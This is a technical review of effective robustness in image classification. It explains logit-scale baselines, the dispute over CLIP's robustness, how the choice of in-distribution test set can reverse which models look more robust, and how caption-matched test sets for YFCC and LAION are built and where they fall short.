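# Measuring effective robustness when models are trained on different data

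## What effective robustness is and which models it compares

In machine learning, effective robustness measures how much more accurate an image classifier is on unfamiliar pictures than its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly every classifier makes more mistakes on pictures from a different source than its training data. Researchers call such a difference between datasets a distribution shift. The shift is natural if both datasets consist of real, unmodified images, as opposed to images altered by artificial noise or by the tiny deliberate pixel changes that attackers use to fool a classifier.

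*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed effective robustness to compare models that had mostly been trained on one dataset, ImageNet. Within a year, others were applying it to models trained on captioned images from the web, which scored far higher than any earlier models. Researchers then disputed how much of that improvement came from the models themselves and how much from the way the measure treats models with different training data.

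### The test sets

Calculating effective robustness requires two test sets. An in-distribution (ID) test set is held-out data from the same kind of source as a model's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has the same classes, but its images were collected differently. Both terms depend on a model's training data, so a test set can be in-distribution for one model and not for another. This hardly mattered when every model in a comparison was trained on ImageNet.

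Five datasets recur in the comparisons of ImageNet classifiers with web-trained models:

- ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its separate held-out set is the usual ID test set.
- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019, following ImageNet's original procedure closely.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions (paintings, sculptures and the like) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
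- ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of ImageNet objects.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

When an OOD set covers only some of the classes, researchers compute ID accuracy on those same classes, which they call class subsampling. Some OOD sets differ from ImageNet much more than others. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-V2 as a test of changes in sampling and collection, and ImageNet-Sketch as a strong shift of modality and style. Even the mild shift to ImageNet-V2 lowers classifiers' accuracy, although people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

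ImageNet-A appears in many tables of robustness results, but studies that fit a baseline often leave it out. It contains labelled images from Flickr and other sites that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that this filtering produces a "knee" in the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy. Models less accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% for its 200 classes. Above that point, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. No single line fits both ranges, and the position of the knee depends on which network was used for filtering. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) excludes ImageNet-A for this reason. Other papers include it in their averages, so figures for "average OOD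 accuracy" from different papers are often not comparable.

### Why accuracy on shifted data is not enough

Comparing two models only by their accuracy on shifted images can mislead, because the model that scores higher may just be a better classifier everywhere. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for model A.

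This matters because ID and OOD accuracy are closely tied. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included both natural and artificial shifts. Of these models, 78 were standard, meaning classifiers trained on ImageNet with no special measure for robustness. Plotting the standard models' ImageNet accuracy against their ImageNet-V2 accuracy gave points almost exactly on a line (r² = 1.00, where 1 means that one accuracy determines the other). For ObjectNet, r² was 0.95. All the models lost accuracy under the shift, and those that did better on ImageNet predictably did better on the shifted set.

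Most techniques designed to improve robustness left models on or near that line under natural shifts. Robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The models above the line were mainly those trained on much more data, and their gains on ImageNet-V2 were modest. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it, but a ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million images was 0.23 points below. The spread was much wider on ImageNet-R, where one model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the line.

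Some papers still present raw OOD accuracy as robustness. *CLIMP* (2026), which introduces a new architecture for learning from images and text, reports that its best version has an average "robustness score" of 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best competing design. A gain of that size could come entirely from better overall classification. By contrast, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) supplements its table of accuracies with a plot of average OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, so readers can see whether a method improves OOD accuracy at a given ImageNet accuracy.

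### The logit scale and the baseline

The line is straightest when both axes use the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x (a number between 0 and 1) by

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, while 90% has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.2. The logit scale stretches the region near 100%, where progress is hard, so going from 80% to 90% covers the same distance as going from 90% to about 95%. A straight line on raw accuracies would eventually predict a score above 100% or below zero, which the logit scale prevents. The inverse function, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit back into an accuracy.

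A baseline function is the curve, fitted to many models, that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. With one ID test set it has the form

baseline(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where x is a model's ID accuracy, w is the slope of the line on the logit scale and b is its height. Ordinary linear regression on the transformed accuracies gives w and b. Effective robustness is the residual, the part of the OOD accuracy that the baseline leaves unexplained:

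effective robustness = OOD accuracy − baseline(ID accuracy).

Shi and colleagues call this version single-ID effective robustness, because the prediction rests on one ID test set.

Suppose a fit gives w = 1 and b = −1.1. A model with 75% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.1, which the baseline maps to 0, so its predicted OOD accuracy is 50%. If it scores 56% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is +6 percentage points. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a logit of 2.2, which the baseline maps to 1.1, so its predicted OOD accuracy is 75%. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is −5 points, even though its OOD accuracy is 14 points higher than the first model's. Effective robustness is in percentage points because we subtract after converting the prediction from logits back to accuracy.

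The meaning of zero effective robustness depends on which models the line is fitted to. Taori and colleagues fitted it only to standard ImageNet models, so a model that scores zero on their scale is as robust as an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same accuracy.

A positive residual also does not prove that a method is useful, because a training technique can raise effective robustness by lowering ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy somewhat less. Taori and colleagues therefore also defined relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model trained with the technique minus that of the same model trained without it. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they were less accurate on those frames than the same models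 without that training.

### How far the line holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the regularity on a much larger scale, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. For 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for nearly all the variation (R² = 0.996). The fit was almost as close for models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and tested on three OOD counterparts, CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, with R² between 0.991 and 0.997. The trend also appeared in satellite images and, less tightly, in photographs from wildlife cameras. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training on a random fraction of CIFAR-10, or stopping early, moved a model along the line without taking it off, so researchers can produce models of many different accuracies with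 little compute and fit a baseline through them.

For some shifts, no line fits the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy well. On tumour images from a hospital that the training data did not cover, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, although it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Effective robustness is a model's residual from the fitted line, so it gives little information about the model when the fit is poor.

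Miller and colleagues also analysed a simple case that produces such a line. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each picture is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian with centre y·μ and standard deviation σ. The shift moves the centre to y·(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. Accuracies are put on the probit scale, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and is similar to the logit scale. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ, the probit of the OOD accuracy is, with high probability, α/γ times the probit of the ID accuracy, up to an error that shrinks like 1/√d. Real images do not follow this Gaussian model, so the result illustrates the linear trend more than it explains it. The result does not apply to a model trained on extra data that carry information about Δ, and such a model may lie above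 the line.

In the same paper, Miller and colleagues openly kept calling CIFAR-10 test accuracy the in-distribution (ID) accuracy of models trained on ImageNet, even though these models had no CIFAR-10 training data. The models did not follow the usual line, but one closer to equal accuracy on both test sets.

### CLIP and the claim that started the dispute

In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues presented CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A CLIP model has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training takes a batch of pictures with captions but no class labels, and adjusts both parts so that each picture's numbers lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. Shi and colleagues trained their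 own CLIP models on batches of 2,048 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and 2,047 wrong ones.

Such a model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a goldfish", runs the sentences through the text part, and assigns a picture to the class whose sentence lies closest to it. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at about 76% accuracy, without using any of ImageNet's training images.

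OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so other groups trained CLIP models on public data. The two pretraining datasets (the data a model first learns from) that matter most here are YFCC-15M and LAION-400M. YFCC-15M contains 15 million image–text pairs, many with user tags, from YFCC-100M, a collection of Flickr photographs and videos. LAION-400M contains 400 million pairs from web pages, which the organisation LAION filtered with an existing CLIP model to keep pictures and texts that matched. Shi and colleagues randomly sampled 15 million of these pairs and called the sample LAION-15M.

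Radford and colleagues, who introduced CLIP, compared zero-shot CLIP models with existing ImageNet models by plotting average accuracy over seven natural distribution shifts against accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes. All the zero-shot models lay far above the ImageNet models' trend line, and they shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and OOD accuracy by up to 75%. This looked like much greater progress than the gains of a point or two on ImageNet-V2 that Taori and colleagues had found from enormous amounts of extra data. Radford and colleagues had reason to expect it, because a classifier trained on ImageNet can exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, and a model that never trained on ImageNet should be unable to.

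Other papers found the same pattern with the same method. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that OpenAI's zero-shot models are substantially above the baseline on the average of five shifted datasets, including ImageNet-A. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also finds higher effective robustness for every CLIP model on natural shifts, but generally no advantage over standard models on the rest of its benchmark. This makes it less plausible that training on captions improves robustness in general. Meanwhile, two other groups had attributed the gain to the pretraining data.

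All of these comparisons put ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis. This is ID accuracy for the standard classifiers, but not for a CLIP model trained on web images. Shi and colleagues showed that the apparent advantage can shift from CLIP to the standard classifiers when a test set drawn from YFCC replaces ImageNet.

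## How the choice of one in-distribution test set decides the winner

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, and scored all of them on ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet group contained ordinary classifiers and some CLIP models, which were trained on ImageNet pictures with captions of the form "A photo of a goldfish". Because CLIP models appear in both groups, a gap between the groups points to the training data more than to the training method.

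The researchers plotted the same models twice, with ImageNet-V2 accuracy on the vertical axis both times. The horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy in one plot and, in the other, accuracy on YFCC images that they had held out of training and labelled automatically. After class subsampling, they fitted one line to the ImageNet models and another to the YFCC models on the logit scale. Each group followed a strong linear trend in both plots.

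Two plots showed the same ImageNet-V2 scores on the vertical axis but used different test sets for the horizontal axis. In each plot, a higher line is usually taken to mean greater robustness. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the line for models trained on YFCC lay above the line for models trained on ImageNet except at extremely low accuracies, so the YFCC models appear more robust. With YFCC accuracy on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet line lay mostly above the YFCC line, so the ImageNet models appear more robust.

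Shi and colleagues found the same reversal with CIFAR-10. They tested CIFAR-10-trained and ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10.2, after mapping some of ImageNet's classes to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The ImageNet-trained models scored higher than CIFAR-10-trained models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but lower than those with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### The arithmetic with two models

An invented example shows how this happens. Model A scores 70% on test set X and 40% on test set Y, while model B scores 40% on X and 70% on Y. Both score 48% on the OOD set. We can think of X as held-out data from A's training source and Y as held-out data from B's. Suppose the baseline is

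logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(ID accuracy) − 0.5.

Subtracting 0.5 from a logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Model A's odds on X are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The baseline lowers them to 1.42, which gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 58.6%. Model B's odds on X are 0.67, which the baseline lowers to 0.40, giving a predicted accuracy of 28.8%.

| ID test set | Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
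|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 70% | 58.6% | 48% | −10.6 |
| X | B | 40% | 28.8% | 48% | +19.2 |
| Y | A | 40% | 28.8% | 48% | +19.2 |
| Y | B | 70% | 58.6% | 48% | −10.6 |

Model B leads by 29.8 points in effective robustness when X is the ID test set, and model A leads by the same amount when Y is. The two models have identical OOD accuracy, so the whole lead comes from the difference between the OOD accuracies that the baseline predicts for them. For simplicity, the example uses one baseline for both test sets, but with real data each ID test set needs its own fit. A baseline that weighted both ID accuracies equally would predict the same OOD accuracy for A and B, which is the idea behind Shi and colleagues' proposed correction.

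### Why a mismatch raises the score

A classifier learns features that help it recognise objects anywhere and patterns specific to its training source, such as typical backgrounds or framing. Both help on held-out data from that source, so a model has an advantage on its own ID test set. It loses some of this advantage on shifted data, and the predictions of a baseline fitted to ImageNet models already include that loss.

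A model trained on other data has no such advantage on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy is lower than that of an ImageNet-trained model that recognises objects equally well, but the mismatch lowers its OOD accuracy much less. The baseline predicts a low OOD accuracy from the low ImageNet accuracy, so the residual is too high. Shi and colleagues explain that when training data and ID test data do not match, ID accuracy and the OOD accuracy predicted from it both tend to be lower, so the model appears more robust.

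In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to a CLIP model's image features, using ImageNet's labelled training set, so that ImageNet became in-distribution for CLIP too. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the seven shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNet-V2, the dataset most like ImageNet, but fell on four of the others, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). CLIP's advantage in effective robustness almost entirely disappeared.

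With the earlier example baseline, which has slope 1 and intercept −1.1 on the logit scale, an increase in ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% raises the predicted OOD accuracy from about 52% to 66%. A model whose OOD accuracy stayed the same would thus lose about 14 points of effective robustness. Radford and colleagues asked whether the extra ImageNet accuracy came mainly from patterns that hold only in ImageNet, and wrote that they had no confident answer.

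Effective robustness can rise even when a model becomes less accurate on every test set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports over a hundred experiments with different wordings of the class names and sentences that CLIP compares with a picture. Some wordings increased effective robustness, but only because they substantially reduced accuracy. Mixing the model's predictions with a random classifier's had the same effect.

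Under the same illustrative baseline, a model with 75% ID accuracy and 50% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of zero. If we replace half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% and 25%. The baseline predicts only about 17% OOD accuracy at 37.5% ID accuracy, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about +8 points. There is no mismatch in training data here, but the cause is similar, because ID accuracy has fallen further than the baseline would predict from the drop in OOD accuracy.

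Miller and colleagues had already seen one side of the CIFAR-10 reversal in 2021 and explained it differently. They took the ImageNet models' smaller drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 as support for the view that training on CIFAR-10 biases a model towards patterns that work better on CIFAR-10's test set than on CIFAR-10.2. The ImageNet models were trained on neither dataset, so they should not have this bias. They still lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, which suggested that its images are also somewhat harder for current methods.

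This explanation rests on the same home advantage, but it treats the lack of one as evidence in favour of the ImageNet models. That is hard to maintain as a general conclusion, because when ImageNet accuracy is on the horizontal axis, the CIFAR-10 models lack the home advantage and come out ahead. The gain from the mismatch also varies between models. The two CLIP models that Miller and colleagues tested lay only slightly above the CIFAR-10 line and below the ImageNet models.

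The result also depends on the OOD set. Both complete reversals occurred on reproductions, which are test sets that researchers built to resemble one of the two training sources. ImageNet-V2 resembles ImageNet, so a model trained on ImageNet has lower accuracy on YFCC but hardly any lower on ImageNet-V2, which makes it look more robust when plotted against YFCC accuracy. ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, is less like either source, and Shi and colleagues found no full reversal there. The YFCC models did better than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy and about as well as ImageNet models of equal YFCC accuracy, so changing the ID test set removed the YFCC models' advantage without giving the ImageNet models one.

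### Claims that rest on ImageNet accuracy alone

The original claim about CLIP's robustness was based on ImageNet as the only ID test set, and so was the best-known attempt to explain it. Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the choice of training data, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and CLIP's contrastive training loss. They concluded that the choice of training data explained almost all of the robustness. The bias from using a single ID test set affects only some of their comparisons.

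In one experiment, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures and named the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained a CLIP model on the pictures with their text and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, so training on text did not add robustness. This finding holds because ImageNet is a suitable ID test set for both.

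Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison on YFCC. They trained a model on the pictures alone, then trained it to recognise ImageNet's classes, using labels found by searching the titles and descriptions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average over the shifted datasets, while a CLIP model trained on YFCC with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness. Both learned from YFCC pictures, and a bias in favour of YFCC models would raise both scores, so the comparison is still reasonable.

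Claims that compare models trained on different data are vulnerable to the choice of in-distribution test set. Fang and colleagues wrote that models trained on YFCC consistently had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, but they controlled only for ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues ran a comparison modelled on this one and found that the result did not hold when they controlled for YFCC accuracy instead.

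Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the approach to six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, again controlling only for ImageNet accuracy. They concluded that the sources differ in the robustness they give a CLIP model and that none is best on every shifted dataset. But the six sources are probably not equally far from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues note that much of ImageNet came from Flickr, as did YFCC. If greater distance from ImageNet inflates the score more, some of the differences between sources could reflect distance rather than robustness.

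*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), published after Shi and colleagues' criticism, still measures CLIP's gain over standard ImageNet models in this way. It also reports that the CLIP models had better relative robustness than the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2. Relative robustness compares OOD accuracies directly, so the choice of ID test set cannot affect it. The disagreement is therefore only over whether the CLIP models' higher accuracy on most of the shifted datasets exceeds what we should expect from their ID accuracy.

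### The case for ImageNet as a common anchor

Nguyen and colleagues give a reason for using ImageNet to evaluate every model. They argue that "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are natural terms when a model trains on data like the ID test set, but that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on a huge, general web collection. They therefore define robustness by the difference in accuracy between two related test sets, such as ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, whatever the model trained on. An ideal model would do equally well on both, since this kind of shift need not affect people's accuracy.

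*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that ran the YFCC experiment, makes the argument more explicitly. It compares 36 models trained on ImageNet labels with 39 trained with language, using ImageNet as the ID test set for all of them. It treats ID and OOD as relative concepts that do not depend on the model, and ImageNet as a "reference anchor dataset" from which to measure every model's change in accuracy. It says this also keeps its results consistent with earlier work.

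ImageNet is also the obvious unshifted test set to pair with the usual OOD sets, because they take their classes from it and ImageNet-V2 copies its collection procedure. A fixed pair of test sets measures how much accuracy a model will lose if its users move from ImageNet-like photographs to sketches, regardless of the model's training data.

Effective robustness, however, also depends on a baseline. In these papers the baseline is fitted to models trained on ImageNet and includes the advantage those models have on the ImageNet test set, so the comparison isn't neutral about training data even when every model is evaluated on the same test sets. And if ID and OOD are relative terms, a YFCC test set could also serve as the ID test set, with a different winner on ImageNet-V2. The argument therefore supports a claim such as "more robust to shifts away from ImageNet", but not the broader claim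 that one model or dataset is more robust than another.

*Interpreting CLIP* uses the narrower wording. It cites the YFCC result, acknowledges that none of the models it considers is significantly more robust when YFCC is the starting point, and limits its study to shifts from ImageNet. It also reports a second measure, the average accuracy on the shifted datasets divided by ImageNet accuracy, and says that this leads to similar insights. That agreement does not help with the choice of ID test set, because the ratio depends on it too. In the two-model example, the ratio on X is 69% for model A and 120% for model B, while on Y it is 120% for A and 69% for B.

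*LCA-on-the-Line* proposes keeping ImageNet as the anchor but replacing accuracy with a measure of how serious each model's mistakes are. The paper found that ImageNet accuracy could not explain the gap between the two kinds of model. The new measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, where confusing an ostrich with a crane is a smaller error than confusing it with a lion. This measure had a strong linear relationship with OOD accuracy across both kinds of model.

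Another objection to using several ID test sets is that it requires several evaluation runs, but this seems minor because running a trained model on one more test set takes little compute compared with training it. A more serious obstacle is that a matching ID test set requires access to the training data or something very like it. Outside researchers cannot hold out such a set for OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose training data is private, so ImageNet remains the convenient choice.

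## Building an in-distribution test set for each training source

ImageNet has a ready-made in-distribution test set because people labelled its images. YFCC and LAION contain web images with text but no class labels, so researchers must assign a class to each test image before they can measure accuracy. Shi and colleagues did this automatically by searching the text for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

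### The caption-matching procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each picture's text with the ImageNet class names. For YFCC-15M the text is the tags that Flickr users added. LAION-15M has no tags, so the whole caption serves instead.
2. Label the picture only if exactly one class matches, and drop it otherwise.
3. Keep the classes that have at least 100 labelled pictures, and take 50 pictures from each.
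4. Remove those pictures from the data on which the models will train.

The YFCC test set has 22,550 images in 451 classes, and the LAION test set has 20,400 images in 408 classes. Both have 50 images per class, as does ImageNet's own held-out set.

Fang and colleagues used a similar search to label YFCC pictures for training, and only 1,694,125 of the 14.8 million pictures (11.4%) matched exactly one class. A caption-matched test set therefore represents a small part of its source.

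The ImageNet-Captions data suggest that tags are the best single field to search. The class name appeared in the tags of 73.8% of the pictures, the titles of 51.6% and the descriptions of 28.9%. It appeared in at least one of the three for 93.8%.

That last figure is how often a picture of a payphone, for example, has "payphone" in its text. It doesn't measure the accuracy of caption-matched labels, which a test set depends on and which is how often a picture with "payphone" in its text shows one. The figure is probably also higher than it would be for ordinary web pictures, because ImageNet's creators found their candidates through image searches for the class names.

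### Which classes remain

Class subsampling keeps only the classes that all the test sets share, so a comparison of ImageNet and YFCC models on ImageNet-V2 can use at most 451 of the 1,000 classes.

Losing classes matters more for OOD sets that start with fewer of them. If the YFCC test set covered the same share of every OOD set, about 90 of ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 51 of ObjectNet's 113 would remain. For LAION, about 82 and 46 would remain. The true overlaps may differ, but results on a few dozen classes depend heavily on which classes those are. The YFCC and LAION comparisons also use different classes, so a one-point difference between their results may not come from the training data.

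The missing classes are not a random selection either. Fang and colleagues list 47 ImageNet classes for which they found no YFCC picture, including sea lion, tiger shark, fountain pen, bee eater and acorn squash. With nearly 15 million Flickr pictures to search, the cause is probably not a lack of pictures but the rule that discards any picture whose caption matches more than one class. Lion, tiger, fountain, bee and acorn are also ImageNet classes, so a caption containing "sea lion" matches two. "Crane" also matches two, one for the bird and one for the machine, and both are on the list. Matching the longest class name first would recover many of the missing classes.

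CIFAR-10 needs a different adjustment because its classes are broad, such as dog, ship and truck, while ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds alone. Shi and colleagues use a mapping from Miller and colleagues that groups ImageNet classes into CIFAR-10 classes, so a model that mistakes a beagle for a basset hound is still marked correct for "dog". The mapping excludes ImageNet classes with no counterpart, such as goldfish and payphone. It avoids caption errors but tests only ten broad classes, so the resulting "ImageNet accuracy" is not comparable with the usual 1,000-class figure.

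### Wrong labels

Many class names have more than one meaning. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) gives the example of the ImageNet class "cougar", which has "puma" as a synonym. On the web, "puma" usually refers to the sportswear brand, so a search for the word finds shoes.

Shirali and Hardt built a labelled set called LAIONet from LAION-400M, using only the text to select pictures. They first found 21 million pictures whose text contained a class name or a synonym. They then used CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption with the class's name and dictionary definition, and required a similarity of at least 0.82 (the maximum is 1). They also dropped pictures with several labels, pictures tagged as unsafe, and pictures in which the class name appeared as writing (1.1% of the samples at that stage). This left 822,000 pictures in 915 classes. Many of the discarded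 pictures probably had correct labels, since they set the similarity threshold as high as they could without losing many classes.

*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a language model for the same purpose. After a search finds captions containing class names and their synonyms, the model removes those that use the word in another sense. The search alone took five hours to retrieve 400 million texts for ImageNet's classes, so matching is feasible at this scale.

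Both methods check only the text, so they do not catch pictures that lack the object named in the caption. A portrait captioned "waiting for the school bus" may contain no bus. A picture may also show two ImageNet classes when its caption names only one. A model that predicts the other class is then marked wrong, even though its answer is reasonable.

Fang and colleagues found indirect signs of label errors when they trained a classifier on their caption-matched YFCC labels. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.1% after one pass through the data to 30.4% after two and 27.1% after five. They cited earlier work showing that stopping early helps when labels are noisy, although ordinary overfitting could also contribute to the drop. Including synonyms in the search raised accuracy from 32.1% to 34.5%, so the benefit of the extra pictures outweighed the harm from synonyms like "puma".

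The main problem for effective robustness is that wrong labels may not affect all models equally. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a web test set are wrong, and that two models each recognise 80% of the correctly labelled pictures. An ImageNet model that never predicts the wrong labels scores 72%. A CLIP model trained on the same source as the test set has seen similar captions, and may have learned to associate "puma" with shoes. If it reproduces half of the wrong labels, it scores 77%. The five extra points would raise the OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts for the CLIP model, and so lower its effective robustness. This bias would work against web-trained models, whereas using ImageNet as the only ID test set favours them.

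Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labelling could give a better test set, but argue that automatic labels already give reasonable results. The strong linear trend between YFCC accuracy and ImageNet-V2 accuracy supports this, because labels that were mostly wrong would have scattered the points. But the trend does not rule out an error that raises the scores of all YFCC models by a similar amount, since those models would still lie on a line.

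### Pictures selected by their text

Even with perfect labels, caption matching selects an unrepresentative sample. A Flickr user may tag a heron and not mention the fence behind it, so the picture can end up in a heron class but almost never in a fence class. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that its counts of words in LAION captions measure how often people mention a concept, not how often they describe one that is visible. The test set also omits the many pictures whose text contains no class name, although models trained on YFCC or LAION learn from them.

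On the other hand, selecting pictures by their text alone may keep them more varied than having people look at them and choose. Shirali and Hardt compared the similarity of pictures within each class and found LAIONet significantly more varied than ImageNet in almost two-thirds of the classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on LAIONet. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two datasets, which suggests that the LAIONet pictures are not much harder, although CLIP's text encoder was also used to select them.

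Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that ImageNet's annotators looked at candidate pictures and favoured typical ones. They tested this on three versions of ImageNet-V2, in which an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of annotators agreed that a picture showed its class. Pictures in the version with the least agreement were about as varied as those in LAIONet, and the versions became more like ImageNet as agreement rose.

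An ID test set should resemble the training data, which favours caption matching for web sources. If annotators chose typical pictures of each class, the test set would resemble ImageNet more than LAION, whose creators did not select images this way. It could then give ImageNet models some of the advantage that a LAION test set should give LAION models. LAION also contains drawings and other renditions, which *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated from the natural images, so a LAION test set may include them.

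### Equal numbers from an unbalanced source

In Fang and colleagues' YFCC labels, the number of pictures per class ranges from one to 280,351 across 953 classes, and the most common class has about a sixth of the total. A random sample of 22,550 pictures would contain about 3,700 from that class and probably none from many others.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that ImageNet classes are extremely unbalanced in LAION-400M, YFCC-15M and several other web datasets, so adding another 15 million images from a different part of the web would not fix the imbalance.

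Taking 50 pictures per class makes the test set comparable with ImageNet's, but it gives every class equal weight, so the average no longer measures how well a model does on a typical labelled picture from the source. Shirali and Hardt found that ImageNet-trained models scored 5 to 10 points lower on LAIONet when classes were weighted by frequency rather than equally, partly because the models did worse on classes of more common objects.

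The change would probably be the opposite for web-trained models. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to be more accurate on classes that are frequent in their training data, though less so than ordinary classifiers. Weighting by frequency would then raise the CLIP models' accuracy on their own source and lower that of ImageNet models. Equal weights may therefore understate web-trained models' advantage on their own source and make them look somewhat more robust.

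The minimum of 100 pictures per class removes rare classes, and class subsampling then removes them from ImageNet and the OOD sets too. ImageNet averages nearly 1,300 training pictures per class, so an ImageNet model's advantage in training pictures is greatest on the classes that are rare in the web data. A fuller evaluation would lower the minimum for some classes and report accuracy with both weightings.

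### Copies left in the training data

Removing a test picture from the training data does not remove its copies. The same product photograph can appear on many web pages, and photographers upload several nearly identical shots to Flickr. A model that has trained on a copy may recall the picture instead of recognising the object, which raises its ID accuracy and so lowers its effective robustness. Shi and colleagues do not describe searching for such copies.

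The risk differs between the two sources. LAION-15M is a random sample of about one in 27 pairs from LAION-400M, so a second copy of a test picture has only about a 4% chance of being in it, though a picture with dozens of copies is still likely to have one there. Similar shots by one photographer can easily all be in YFCC-15M, because it is not a small random sample.

The problem is worse for models that other groups trained. Shi and colleagues also evaluated downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and YFCC-15M, the full collections from which the test pictures came. These models were very probably trained on the test pictures, because their developers could not have known which pictures to leave out.

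Fang and colleagues used software that detects near-identical images to match the pictures in ImageNet-Captions to ImageNet's training set. The same search between a test set and its training source would show which test pictures have copies in the source. If a model is much more accurate on those pictures than on others in the same classes, its in-distribution accuracy is too high, and the copies should be removed from the test set.

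### Checking labels by hand or with newer models

Assigning one of 1,000 classes to a picture is slow for a person, but checking a proposed label requires only a yes-or-no answer. The YFCC and LAION test sets have 42,950 pictures in total. At five seconds each, one person could check them all in about 60 hours, and three people checking every picture independently would need about 180 hours combined. Dog breeds and other difficult classes would take longer, but this is still little work compared with training the many models the comparison requires.

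A smaller check is enough to estimate the error rate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking a random 1,000 pictures gives the rate to within about 2 percentage points. Such a check is worth doing for any caption-matched test set, and it would have made Shi and colleagues' claim about reasonable results easier to assess.

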